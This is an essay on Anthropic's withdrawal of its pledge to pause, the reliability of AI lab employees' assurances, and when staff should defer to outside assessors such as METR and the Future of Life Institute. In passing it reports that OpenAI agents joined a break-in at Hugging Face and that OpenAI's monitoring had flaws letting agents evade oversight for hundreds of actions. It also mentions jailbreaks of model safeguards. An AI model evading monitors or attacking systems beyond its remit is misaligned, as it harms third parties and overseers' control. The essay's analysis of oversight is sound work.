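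Karnofsky defends the revision on two grounds. One is that Anthropic was always free to make it. That is procedurally correct, and Karnofsky seems to have been consistent. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, when METR suggested that cautious companies might need to continue if others raced ahead. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky never gave him the impression he got from other employees. But the first RSP contained no general exception for rivals racing ahead. Dropping its central pledge because rivals would not match it was neither an incremental change nor a response to the kind of emergency Anthropic had described.

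His other argument is that the new policy is safer. People generally understood the old one to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached a level that Anthropic's leaders thought they were reasonably likely to reach within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. He expected some rivals to treat a pause as an opportunity, and he doubted that it would persuade governments, because the evidence of danger would probably be ambiguous. Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

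Under the old policy, Anthropic would have to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed the next threshold. Karnofsky also said that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed it, which outsiders could not easily have seen, although he did not think that staff had made unreasonable decisions. If he is right, the pledge made Anthropic's intentions look more trustworthy but made its risk assessments less trustworthy. His account supports his case for dropping the pledge, but it is more believable because it also casts doubt on his own company's assessments.

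Karnofsky had strong reasons to prefer the new policy, which he had spent about a year promoting. In a 2023 post on pausing AI, he declared a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. A long pause could cost them a great deal. One commenter was astonished that people had written so much about the revision without mentioning this.

His stake matters little where readers can check his argument. For example, they can look up the report he cites by the research organisation RAND, which states that its highest level of security is not currently possible. His stake matters much more when he judges that a pause would have alarmed nobody. However, he already worried in the 2023 post that a partial pause might leave AI development to less cautious people, so he did not invent that worry to defend the revision.

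### How outsiders reacted

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do useful safety research. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

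They still worried that other companies might weaken their policies without publishing anything like the Risk Reports, and that Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work. They also thought that if the problem is that no company can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should, by its own logic, be campaigning harder for regulation.

Mowshowitz was angrier. He thought withdrawing the pledge openly was much better than quietly breaking it later, but that Anthropic had still broken promises people had relied on. In his view, a company that does this should lose some trust even if the decision is right, and Anthropic's staff should now describe their plans as intentions rather than commitments.

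According to Mowshowitz, hardly anyone in the dispute wanted Anthropic to pause merely because its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required it. Habryka wanted the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he called the old RSP unworkable and thought that stopping because of it would be a mistake. The critics and Karnofsky therefore agreed on more than their tone suggests. They disagreed mainly about how much less people should believe Anthropic in future.

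### Honesty, knowledge or power?

An employee's assurance that their lab will stop if its models become dangerous depends on at least three things: the leaders must mean it, the plan must be workable, and whoever runs the company later must stick to it when it becomes expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the second has a 60 per cent chance given the first, and the third has a 50 per cent chance given both. The assurance then has only a 27 per cent chance of coming true. An outsider who asked only whether the employee and the leaders were sincere would be far too confident.

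There is little evidence that Anthropic's staff were lying in 2023. Hubinger said in 2026 that he had been answering a complaint that the text was unclear, not promising that it would never change. He added that his case for these policies had always depended on governments turning them into law, which he now considers extremely unlikely. His 2023 article supports the second point. His first point is less convincing because the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and no wording can settle that if the company can rewrite it. But Thomas thinks critics have taken Hubinger's reply out of context.

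Honesty becomes a bigger problem in 2025. According to Thomas, many staff could see early discussion of something like the new policy by January, and Karnofsky began pushing for it in February. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, still opened by describing the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The company had not yet decided on the change, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved it only shortly before the announcement. But an employee who knew of the discussions and still told a job candidate that the pledge was firm would have left out important information.

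The staff's knowledge was more clearly at fault. Habryka says he repeatedly told employees that Anthropic could not make its models safe from state-backed hackers and would change the requirement before having to meet it. Almost all of them dismissed this, and many told him to defer to Jason Clinton, the company's security chief, because Habryka had only an amateur background in security. Karnofsky's account of the security problem now largely agrees with Habryka's. Google's employees made a similar mistake when they bet on their own deadlines.

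The problem arose partly because people inside and outside the company were relying on one another. Karnofsky helped promote these policies before he joined Anthropic. He already thought that security against states was unachievable if powerful AI came very soon, but he assumed that companies knew better than he did what they could achieve and would object to anything impossible. Anthropic adopted demanding standards, and its employees then cited those standards to outsiders as evidence that the company could meet them.

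Anthropic staff disagreed about what they had promised. Some believed that ASL-3 security meant stopping a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought this was never the aim. Two honest employees could therefore have given an outsider different assurances about the same requirement. Staff also misjudged politics, as Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, said the company had expected a more promising environment for regulation and cooperation by 2026.

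In 2023, Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that the security requirements would force Anthropic to pause. Habryka doubted it and set up a public prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market's estimate was near zero. Hubinger had cautioned that the company might not announce an internal pause, but Habryka seems to have been right. Other critics have less evidence that they predicted correctly. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist, claimed credit for having called the policy empty, but a reader who wanted to give him that credit had to ask where he had said so beforehand.

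Even honest, well-informed employees had no power to keep the promise. The board could change the RSP, and no outsider could enforce it in court. The main penalty for weakening it was that people would be angry. Karnofsky thinks treating any loosening as dishonourable is unhealthy because it makes companies afraid to correct mistakes. Mowshowitz answers that the anger was the enforcement mechanism. Both have a point, but if companies should be free to revise their policies without penalty, employees should not describe those policies as binding.

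An employee could therefore have answered every question truthfully in 2023 and still left the listener with a false belief about 2026. Employees could safely have said only that a pause was current policy and that they would object if it changed.

### Did Anthropic say it would not push the frontier?

Ruben Bloom, another critic, describes an assurance that predates the RSP. He says that in 2022, employees defending their work at Anthropic told him the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. When that stopped being true, he says, the RSP became the reason to trust the company. Mowshowitz had also had the impression that Anthropic was committed to not pushing the frontier. By April 2026 he considered Claude Opus 4.6 and the programming tool Claude Code to be very clearly at the frontier, and he complained that people now denied there had ever been a promise.

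The evidence here is much weaker than for the pause. Habryka believes Anthropic made such a promise, but concedes that the evidence is largely private and looks ambiguous from outside. Mowshowitz accepts that people may have passed on stronger versions of what they had heard, but he mainly blames Anthropic for knowing that many people believed it had made the promise and not correcting them.

Thomas thinks that talk of not pushing the frontier mattered significantly more than the RSP in recruiting people worried about safety. Some employees may therefore have joined because of an assurance whose exact wording nobody has established, and they could have sincerely repeated it to later recruits.

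### Promises at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, is an older example of a leader who could not guarantee what a parent company would do. He turned down higher offers and sold DeepMind to Google, which had promised an ethics board. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, could recall no other exception to his rule that AI companies abandon expensive safety promises when the time comes to keep them. According to Yudkowsky, Hassabis kept his side of the bargain but Google did not. A DeepMind employee who told a recruit about the board at the time could have been honest and well informed.

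Whether OpenAI kept its promise of computing power for safety research is still in dispute, but the company did sign the contracts it had said it was finalising with outside safety assessors. This was an easy promise to keep, since the work was nearly done and OpenAI controlled the outcome. An assurance about what a company will do years later at great cost is much less likely to be kept.

### Assurances that fared better

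Anthropic did carry out part of the original RSP. It introduced the ASL-3 protections and, as Williams and Freund point out, did not lower them in 2026. Karnofsky believes that without something like the RSP, Anthropic's models would be easier to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Habryka replied that about ten hours' work could get past the safeguards on almost any model. But his example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections did not cover at the time. The researchers behind that example said they later broke the biological safeguards too, with about 40 hours' work, and that the weakness was fixed after they reported it. Habryka accepted that he might have been wrong.

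Hubinger's hopes for the wider effects of these policies also partly came true. Eleven other companies adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. But Hubinger's argument depended most on governments requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in certain circumstances, and Karnofsky says they have not come close to doing so.

Neel Nanda's 2024 forecast about Anthropic's policy work has proved fairly accurate. He expected the company to push for more of the policies he favoured than any other lab would, though perhaps not as hard as he wanted. He worked at Google DeepMind by then, so he was rating a competitor above his own employer. One critic replied that this might be true only by a tiny margin, and that Anthropic had so far opposed every proposal he had heard of.

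The first test was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Anthropic asked for amendments that critics thought would weaken it. After legislators made many of them, Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it more plainly than Amodei, so Nanda's bet arguably failed on this bill.

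Anthropic did better on SB 53, which it endorsed in September 2025, shortly before it became law. Its record on New York's RAISE Act is more mixed, because co-founder Jack Clark publicly criticised an earlier version of the bill. The leaked draft of a federal bill is even harder to score, because it would override certain state laws. Nanda never listed the policies he had in mind, so someone who mainly wanted SB 53 would probably say that he is winning the bet, but someone who mainly wanted to protect state laws might not. He could also win if Anthropic did very little, as long as the other labs did less.

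The training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 gave some support to Karnofsky's claim that a company can pause training without having committed to it in advance. But the pauses were only partial, and they followed incidents, whereas the original RSP was supposed to stop training before a model became dangerous.

Mowshowitz has more hope that a lab will take a stand now than that it will keep a promise to take one later, and he gives Anthropic credit for standing by its principles in a confrontation with the US Department of War. He has also said that if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period when doing so seriously hurts the company, he will say publicly that he was wrong about the RSP.

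## Should employees defer to outside assessments of their lab?

The Anthropic employees who dismissed Oliver Habryka's warning about the RSP's security requirements would have done better to adopt his judgement in place of their own. But many of them were already deferring to the company's security chief, who looked like a better authority. An employee who wants to defer still has to decide whom to trust and on which questions.

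### The case for deferring

An employee who doubts their own impartiality gains little by asking colleagues who share the same bias. People who have never worked at the lab have biases too, but mostly different ones, so they tend to make different mistakes.

Rival labs give employees another reason for doubt. Suppose the staff of five labs each believe that their own lab is the most responsible of the five. At most one group is right. Without evidence that the other four groups lack, employees at any of these labs should give their belief no more than about a 20 per cent chance of being true. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed a similar problem with one of his own beliefs. He accepted a distinction between statements that are true by definition and those that are true because of facts about the world, as did most of his contemporaries who had studied at Oxford. Those who had studied at Harvard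 mostly rejected it, and he suspected that he would have too if he had studied there.

The argument from rival labs is weaker than it seems, because all five labs could do more good than harm even though only one can be the most responsible. Each claim to do more good than harm compares one lab with a world that still contains the other four. Lab staff also defend their work in different ways. Of three lab employees in a 2025 online discussion about whether lab staff should publicly call for a ban on superintelligence, only one relied on their lab being better than its rivals. That employee, an Anthropic researcher who worked on capabilities, thought a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be better than the present course, but wanted Anthropic to have more influence. An OpenAI employee felt good about advancing capabilities because the technology helps people, and thought AI had only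 a tiny chance of killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind argued that their own work there was good for the world.

Some employees can also point to evidence that outsiders would accept. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of nine companies and gave xAI a failing grade. An Anthropic employee who thinks their lab is more careful than xAI therefore has better grounds than an xAI employee who thinks the opposite. But the most careful of the nine companies could still do more harm than good.

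### Setting the disputed judgement aside

David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), argues that when someone disagrees with you, you should judge their reliability on grounds that don't depend on the reasoning in dispute. In his best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One works out that each owes $43, and the other gets $45. The first can't conclude that the second made a mistake just because the answer wasn't $43, since that calculation is what they disagree about. But if the second had drunk more wine, the first could fairly cite that, because it is a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the calculation.

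An employee breaks Christensen's rule by reasoning that critics must misunderstand the lab because they call it harmful. The employee could acceptably discount a critic who hadn't read the lab's published risk reports, or whose confident predictions had often failed. Employees can also give their own judgment more weight because they have seen more evidence, but they have to estimate how much more without assuming that the evidence favours the lab. Some of the staff who spoke to Buck Shlegeris said that private information hadn't changed their views much.

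In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga gives a more exact rule. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before working through the question, of being right in a disagreement of that kind.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee answers yes-or-no questions about their own team's safety practice correctly 95 per cent of the time and an outsider does so 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the chance that the employee is right is

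(0.95 × 0.30) ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.89

Suppose the employee is right 55 per cent of the time about what rivals would have done without the lab, and the outsider 60 per cent. The same calculation gives a 0.45 probability that the employee is right when the two disagree. The employee should hold firm on the first question and lean slightly towards the outsider on the second.

Elga argues that rejecting this rule leads to an absurd result. Suppose an employee and an equally reliable critic disagree about forty claims, and each time the employee decides that the critic is probably wrong. The employee could then treat the critic's forty supposed mistakes as evidence of being the better judge, although nobody has checked any of the claims. Staff who remember many foolish criticisms of their lab may partly be remembering their own unchecked judgments that the criticisms were foolish.

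Elga's rule lets employees take account of what they have seen. If you trust an adviser's judgement but know something the adviser doesn't, Elga thinks you should believe what you expect the adviser would believe if they also had your evidence. He calls such an adviser a guru. An employee can apply this by asking what a fair-minded outsider would conclude after seeing everything the employee has seen. In principle, this answers the complaint that outsiders lack the facts, but the employee still has to guess how the outsider would react, and a biased employee will probably guess that the outsider would be impressed.

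Elga applies the same idea to a person's future self, which helps in thinking about Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who saw the subject differently and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. But he would not promise to keep his views from moving towards his colleagues', because he saw no strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions.

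Carlsmith was right to refuse, because after two years at Anthropic he will know much more than he did in 2025. But his judgement may also be worse by then. Elga's version of the test is whether the Carlsmith of 2025 would have changed his mind if shown the same evidence. Nobody can be certain of the answer, but other people can use his earlier writing to help him estimate it.

### The case against deferring

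Elga limits how far his rule applies to large disputes. He describes two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate who also disagree about many connected moral and factual questions. If one of them sets those questions aside, she has little left on which to judge the other's reliability, so she need not treat the other as an equal. Lab employees and critics are often in this position. They disagree about whether the lab does harm, and also about how hard it is to make AI safe, whether rivals would stop and whether governments would act. This weakens the case for deference, but it excuses both sides from listening, not just the employees, and it doesn't apply to narrower disputes about what a lab did.

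The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that views like Elga's give too little weight to the original evidence. If one person has reasoned correctly from the evidence and the other has made a mistake, Kelly thinks the first has more reason to keep their view, even if the two looked equally reliable beforehand. An engineer who has watched a safeguard fail shouldn't become less sure that it failed because an outside panel gave the company a good grade. But the person who made the mistake usually feels just as confident, so Kelly's point is of limited use to an employee working out which of the two they are.

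The biggest practical obstacle to deferring is that outsiders disagree. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index thought that Anthropic and other leading companies were moving the goalposts by weakening their pledges to pause, and the index recommends that Anthropic reverse the change. Williams and Freund, who also work outside the company, came to prefer the new policy. An employee who wanted to defer could find a respectable outsider on either side. They would be tempted to choose the one who agreed with them, which would bring back the bias that deference was meant to remove. They could reduce this temptation by choosing an assessor before knowing the verdict.

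Outsiders also have stakes, including grievances, audiences and sometimes hopes of donations from lab staff. These deserve the same scrutiny as an employee's shares. An outsider's stake is a reason to defer less to that person, but it doesn't make the employee's own view more reliable.

Deference can also destroy information. If employees adopt outsiders' verdicts while outsiders treat employees' willingness to stay as a sign that the lab is sound, each group repeats the other. Something like this happened with the RSP's security requirements. An employee can guard against this by separating what their own evidence suggests from what they believe after allowing for everyone else's views. They can act on the combined view while still telling people what their own evidence suggests.

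In another online discussion, about whether lab staff could ever accept that their work was harmful, one participant made a less formal case for self-doubt. They compared asking whether one's work does good to asking whether an ex-girlfriend was right about the break-up. In their view, everyone is deluded about such things, and thinking harder only gives people more time to reassure themselves. Another participant replied that avoiding delusion takes the same sort of thinking as mending a kitchen sink. The second view seems closer to the truth, but a person mending a sink can see whether it still leaks. An employee gets no such feedback about their lab's net impact, so they need other people's judgement more.

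### Which outside assessments exist

The broadest outside assessment that employees could defer to is the Future of Life Institute's index, whose newest edition came out in July 2026. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The reviewers worked from public material and a survey that only five of the companies answered. The evidence cutoff was 3 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, so the grades don't reflect that incident.

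The institute admits that it can't verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also can't see what they spend on protecting their models from theft, and it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure. An employee may know a lot about their own lab's security spending and safety culture.

The overall grades also depend on choices a reader might dispute. The institute averages the six areas equally, so existential safety, which covers how well a company is preparing to control systems at least as capable as people, counts for a sixth of the total. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored D+ there, so someone who worries mainly about extinction could read the index as a tie between them. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Recording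 this may be fair, but an employee who thinks the prohibition is a mistake has a reason to discount that part of the grade.

Other assessors have had far more access but a much narrower scope. In August 2026, METR and Redwood published reports on the Hugging Face break-in the same day OpenAI published its own. According to all three, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack. METR examined how the agents reasoned and worked together, but it depended on OpenAI for access to their reasoning. OpenAI now cites an investigation of the incident as part of its years of work with outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

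In September Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an earlier trial at OpenAI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* sets out Anthropic's terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives some of the terms for one of OpenAI's four assessors. Mowshowitz quotes others.

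| Assessors | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, all nine companies | Public material and survey answers | Anything |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | One researcher each for three weeks, escorted on site, with internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the assessors could not independently disclose the redactions |
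| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people with laptops, office space and tools much like those of the company's own risk assessors | Their own findings, less some narrow categories; they can say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether they agree |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

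Anthropic has moved closer to its promise than OpenAI has. It encourages employees to talk to METR's staff as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but only METR has the highest level of access so far. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

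OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the four assessors are good choices doing valuable work, but that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

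An Anthropic employee who disagrees with METR can tell it what they think it missed, and can give its conclusion more weight if METR still disagrees. Because of the rule about unapproved employees, most OpenAI employees can't do this without their employer finding out.

METR's work at Anthropic also shows how little of the evidence may reach the public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and if so, the redactions reduce a danger that critics care about. They also protect Anthropic's lead. Readers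 mostly have to trust METR, though it was free to tell them how much was missing.

Even METR couldn't fully resolve how much acceleration was happening inside the company. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite unsure how to put it together, so more access alone would not have settled the question. Acceleration inside a company is also only one of the factors that determine that company's effect on the wider race.

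METR has also carried out several reviews of Anthropic's regular risk reports over the past year. The company's current RSP requires much less. As Williams and Freund explain, an independent reviewer has to examine a report only when both the model passes a very high capability threshold and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. The company could stop the additional reviews without breaking its policy.

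All of these assessors except the Future of Life Institute depend on a lab's permission. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may reduce one kind of pressure. But an assessor who hopes to be invited back has some reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI, even if no contract requires it. Regulators and courts depend less on a lab's permission. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case continues, the state may obtain documents that OpenAI would never have shown an invited assessor. The state is a party to the dispute, though, so its claims need testing too.

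None of these assessments estimates a lab's net impact. The index has no indicator for what would have happened without the company, and it would not include a firm that chose never to build a frontier model. Apollo is examining an important but different question, whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers. People who try to estimate net impact mostly offer rough guesses. One critic guessed that Anthropic does 75 units of harm for each dollar it spends, compared with 100 for an average AI company, but thought it might turn out to be the worst of all if its safety work made regulation seem unnecessary. Another thought Anthropic did more damage than OpenAI, but that the figures could be off by orders of magnitude.

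### Deferring on some parts and not others

Employees should defer more on some of the five parts of net impact than on others. On internal safety practice, they should usually trust what they have seen on their own team over a grade compiled from public documents. They have less reason to trust their impression of other teams. In their three-week trial at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in its monitoring system, including one that could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions. An OpenAI employee who had assumed the system worked should have changed their mind.

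Employees can also check some outside assessments in a way the public can't. Under its RSP, Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular clearance. Those employees could compare the full report with the public one and judge whether an outsider would have reached a different conclusion after reading the redacted passages. This is close to Elga's question about the adviser who lacks some evidence.

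Neither employees nor outsiders are clearly better placed to assess leaders' honesty and judgement. Employees hear executives answer questions in private, but those answers may mislead them. Outsiders rely mainly on the public record. The Future of Life Institute's researchers concluded that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring messages didn't match the companies' commercial conduct and position on legislation. An employee could reasonably predict what leaders will do next from their past promises and decisions alone, then adjust that prediction only for private evidence the employee could describe to a sceptic.

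Employees should defer most on the race between labs and on policy, where working at one company gives them little advantage and their stake may bias them a lot. Outsiders disagree about these questions too, so deferring will often mean becoming less certain rather than adopting a particular critic's view. The same applies to how hard it is to make AI safe. An alignment researcher at a lab may be among the best-informed people in the world on that subject, but so are some researchers elsewhere who disagree with them.

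Partial deference can change an employee's overall verdict even if they don't change their view of what they have seen. Suppose an employee rates the lab's safety practice at +4 and its effect on the race at −1, for a total of +3. If they then accept that outsiders are better judges of the race and adopt the outsiders' average estimate of −5, the total falls to −1. The employee may still think, perhaps correctly, that the safety team does excellent work.

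This doesn't automatically mean they should resign. The Anthropic researcher who favoured a moratorium already agreed with many outside critics about the race, and stayed because they thought Anthropic's influence was valuable and saw no sign that enough people at other labs would also hold back. The researcher should probably defer, at least in part, to people who don't work at Anthropic about whether enough people at other labs would hold back.

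### Conditions for leaving

An employee who expects their judgement to drift can write down in advance what would make them leave. Carlsmith did a little of this when he said that being unable to write publicly as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to go. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, has gone further. He wrote some conditions before joining and others as new subjects came up, and he published a sample. He would leave if he thought Anthropic was on balance bad for the world, if the company abolished its Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement, or if he lost trust in the integrity of its leaders. He would also quit over a "severe or willful violation" of the RSP, or if the company misled the public about it. He promised not to count his pay or his pledged donations as reasons to stay or keep quiet.

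Publishing these conditions took some courage and lets other people hold him to them. But two of them mostly restate the problem. If years at a lab have made an employee too trusting, they won't notice that its leaders have become untrustworthy or its work harmful.

The condition about the Trust is much clearer, but it mentions only abolition, so a Trust that kept all its powers and never used them would not meet it. A critic argued that the Trust already had little influence in practice, despite its formal power to appoint most of the board. Hatfield-Dodds answered that the Trust is consulted on changes to the RSP and receives safety reports before the company releases models.

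Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause in February 2026 tested the condition about the RSP. Asked why this didn't count, Hatfield-Dodds replied that updating a policy and violating it are completely different actions. Examples of what he would regard as serious violations included knowingly misleading readers of a risk report, over-redacting reports for external reviewers, retaliating against someone who reported a breach, and going ahead with a model without approval from the board and the Trust on the grounds that it added little to the existing risk. He thought the new policy was a better response to the situation than the old one, which he believed would not have led to good outcomes if the company had followed it. He said that a bad enough update might have met one of his other conditions, but that this one did not.

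That is a reasonable reading of the word "violation", and he wasn't alone in preferring the new policy. If he had promised to resign over any change to the pause pledge, he would have had to leave over a change he considered an improvement. But his condition also covered misleading the public. Another critic argued that most people had understood the RSP to mean that Anthropic would not release dangerous systems, not that it would refrain until it announced a change of mind, and that the company could easily have corrected them. Holden Karnofsky accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the pledge was binding.

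Whether this meets the condition depends on whether "severe or willful" applies to misleading the public as well as to violating the policy, a question a reader had raised before the argument over the new policy. If it applies to both, a false impression that the company merely failed to correct might not count. If it applies only to violating the policy, Karnofsky's admission comes close to satisfying the condition. That reader already believed that Anthropic had somewhat willfully misled the public and its own staff about the RSP, but didn't consider it severe.

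An employee's conditions can therefore fail in the same way as the company's pledge. An employee can revise a private commitment sincerely and for good reasons, just when keeping it would be hard. A new case can also easily fall outside the wording, as the redactions in METR's November study show. Anthropic withheld most of the important evidence from the public, but METR had seen it, so this probably wouldn't meet a condition about over-redaction "for external reviewers". Someone who had written "over-redacting risk assessments" would have had a harder decision.

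Employees can make their conditions harder to reinterpret by choosing two or three people with no stake in the lab, in advance, to say when one has been met. This requires much less deference than accepting an outsider's view of the lab's net impact, because the outsiders would answer only a narrow question that the employee had chosen. It works best for events that the outsiders can observe without confidential information. At Anthropic, for example, an employee could resolve to leave if METR reported that the company had withheld evidence to hide an unfavourable finding. METR has the right to comment publicly on whether redactions are justified, so neither the employee nor Anthropic would decide whether the condition had been met.
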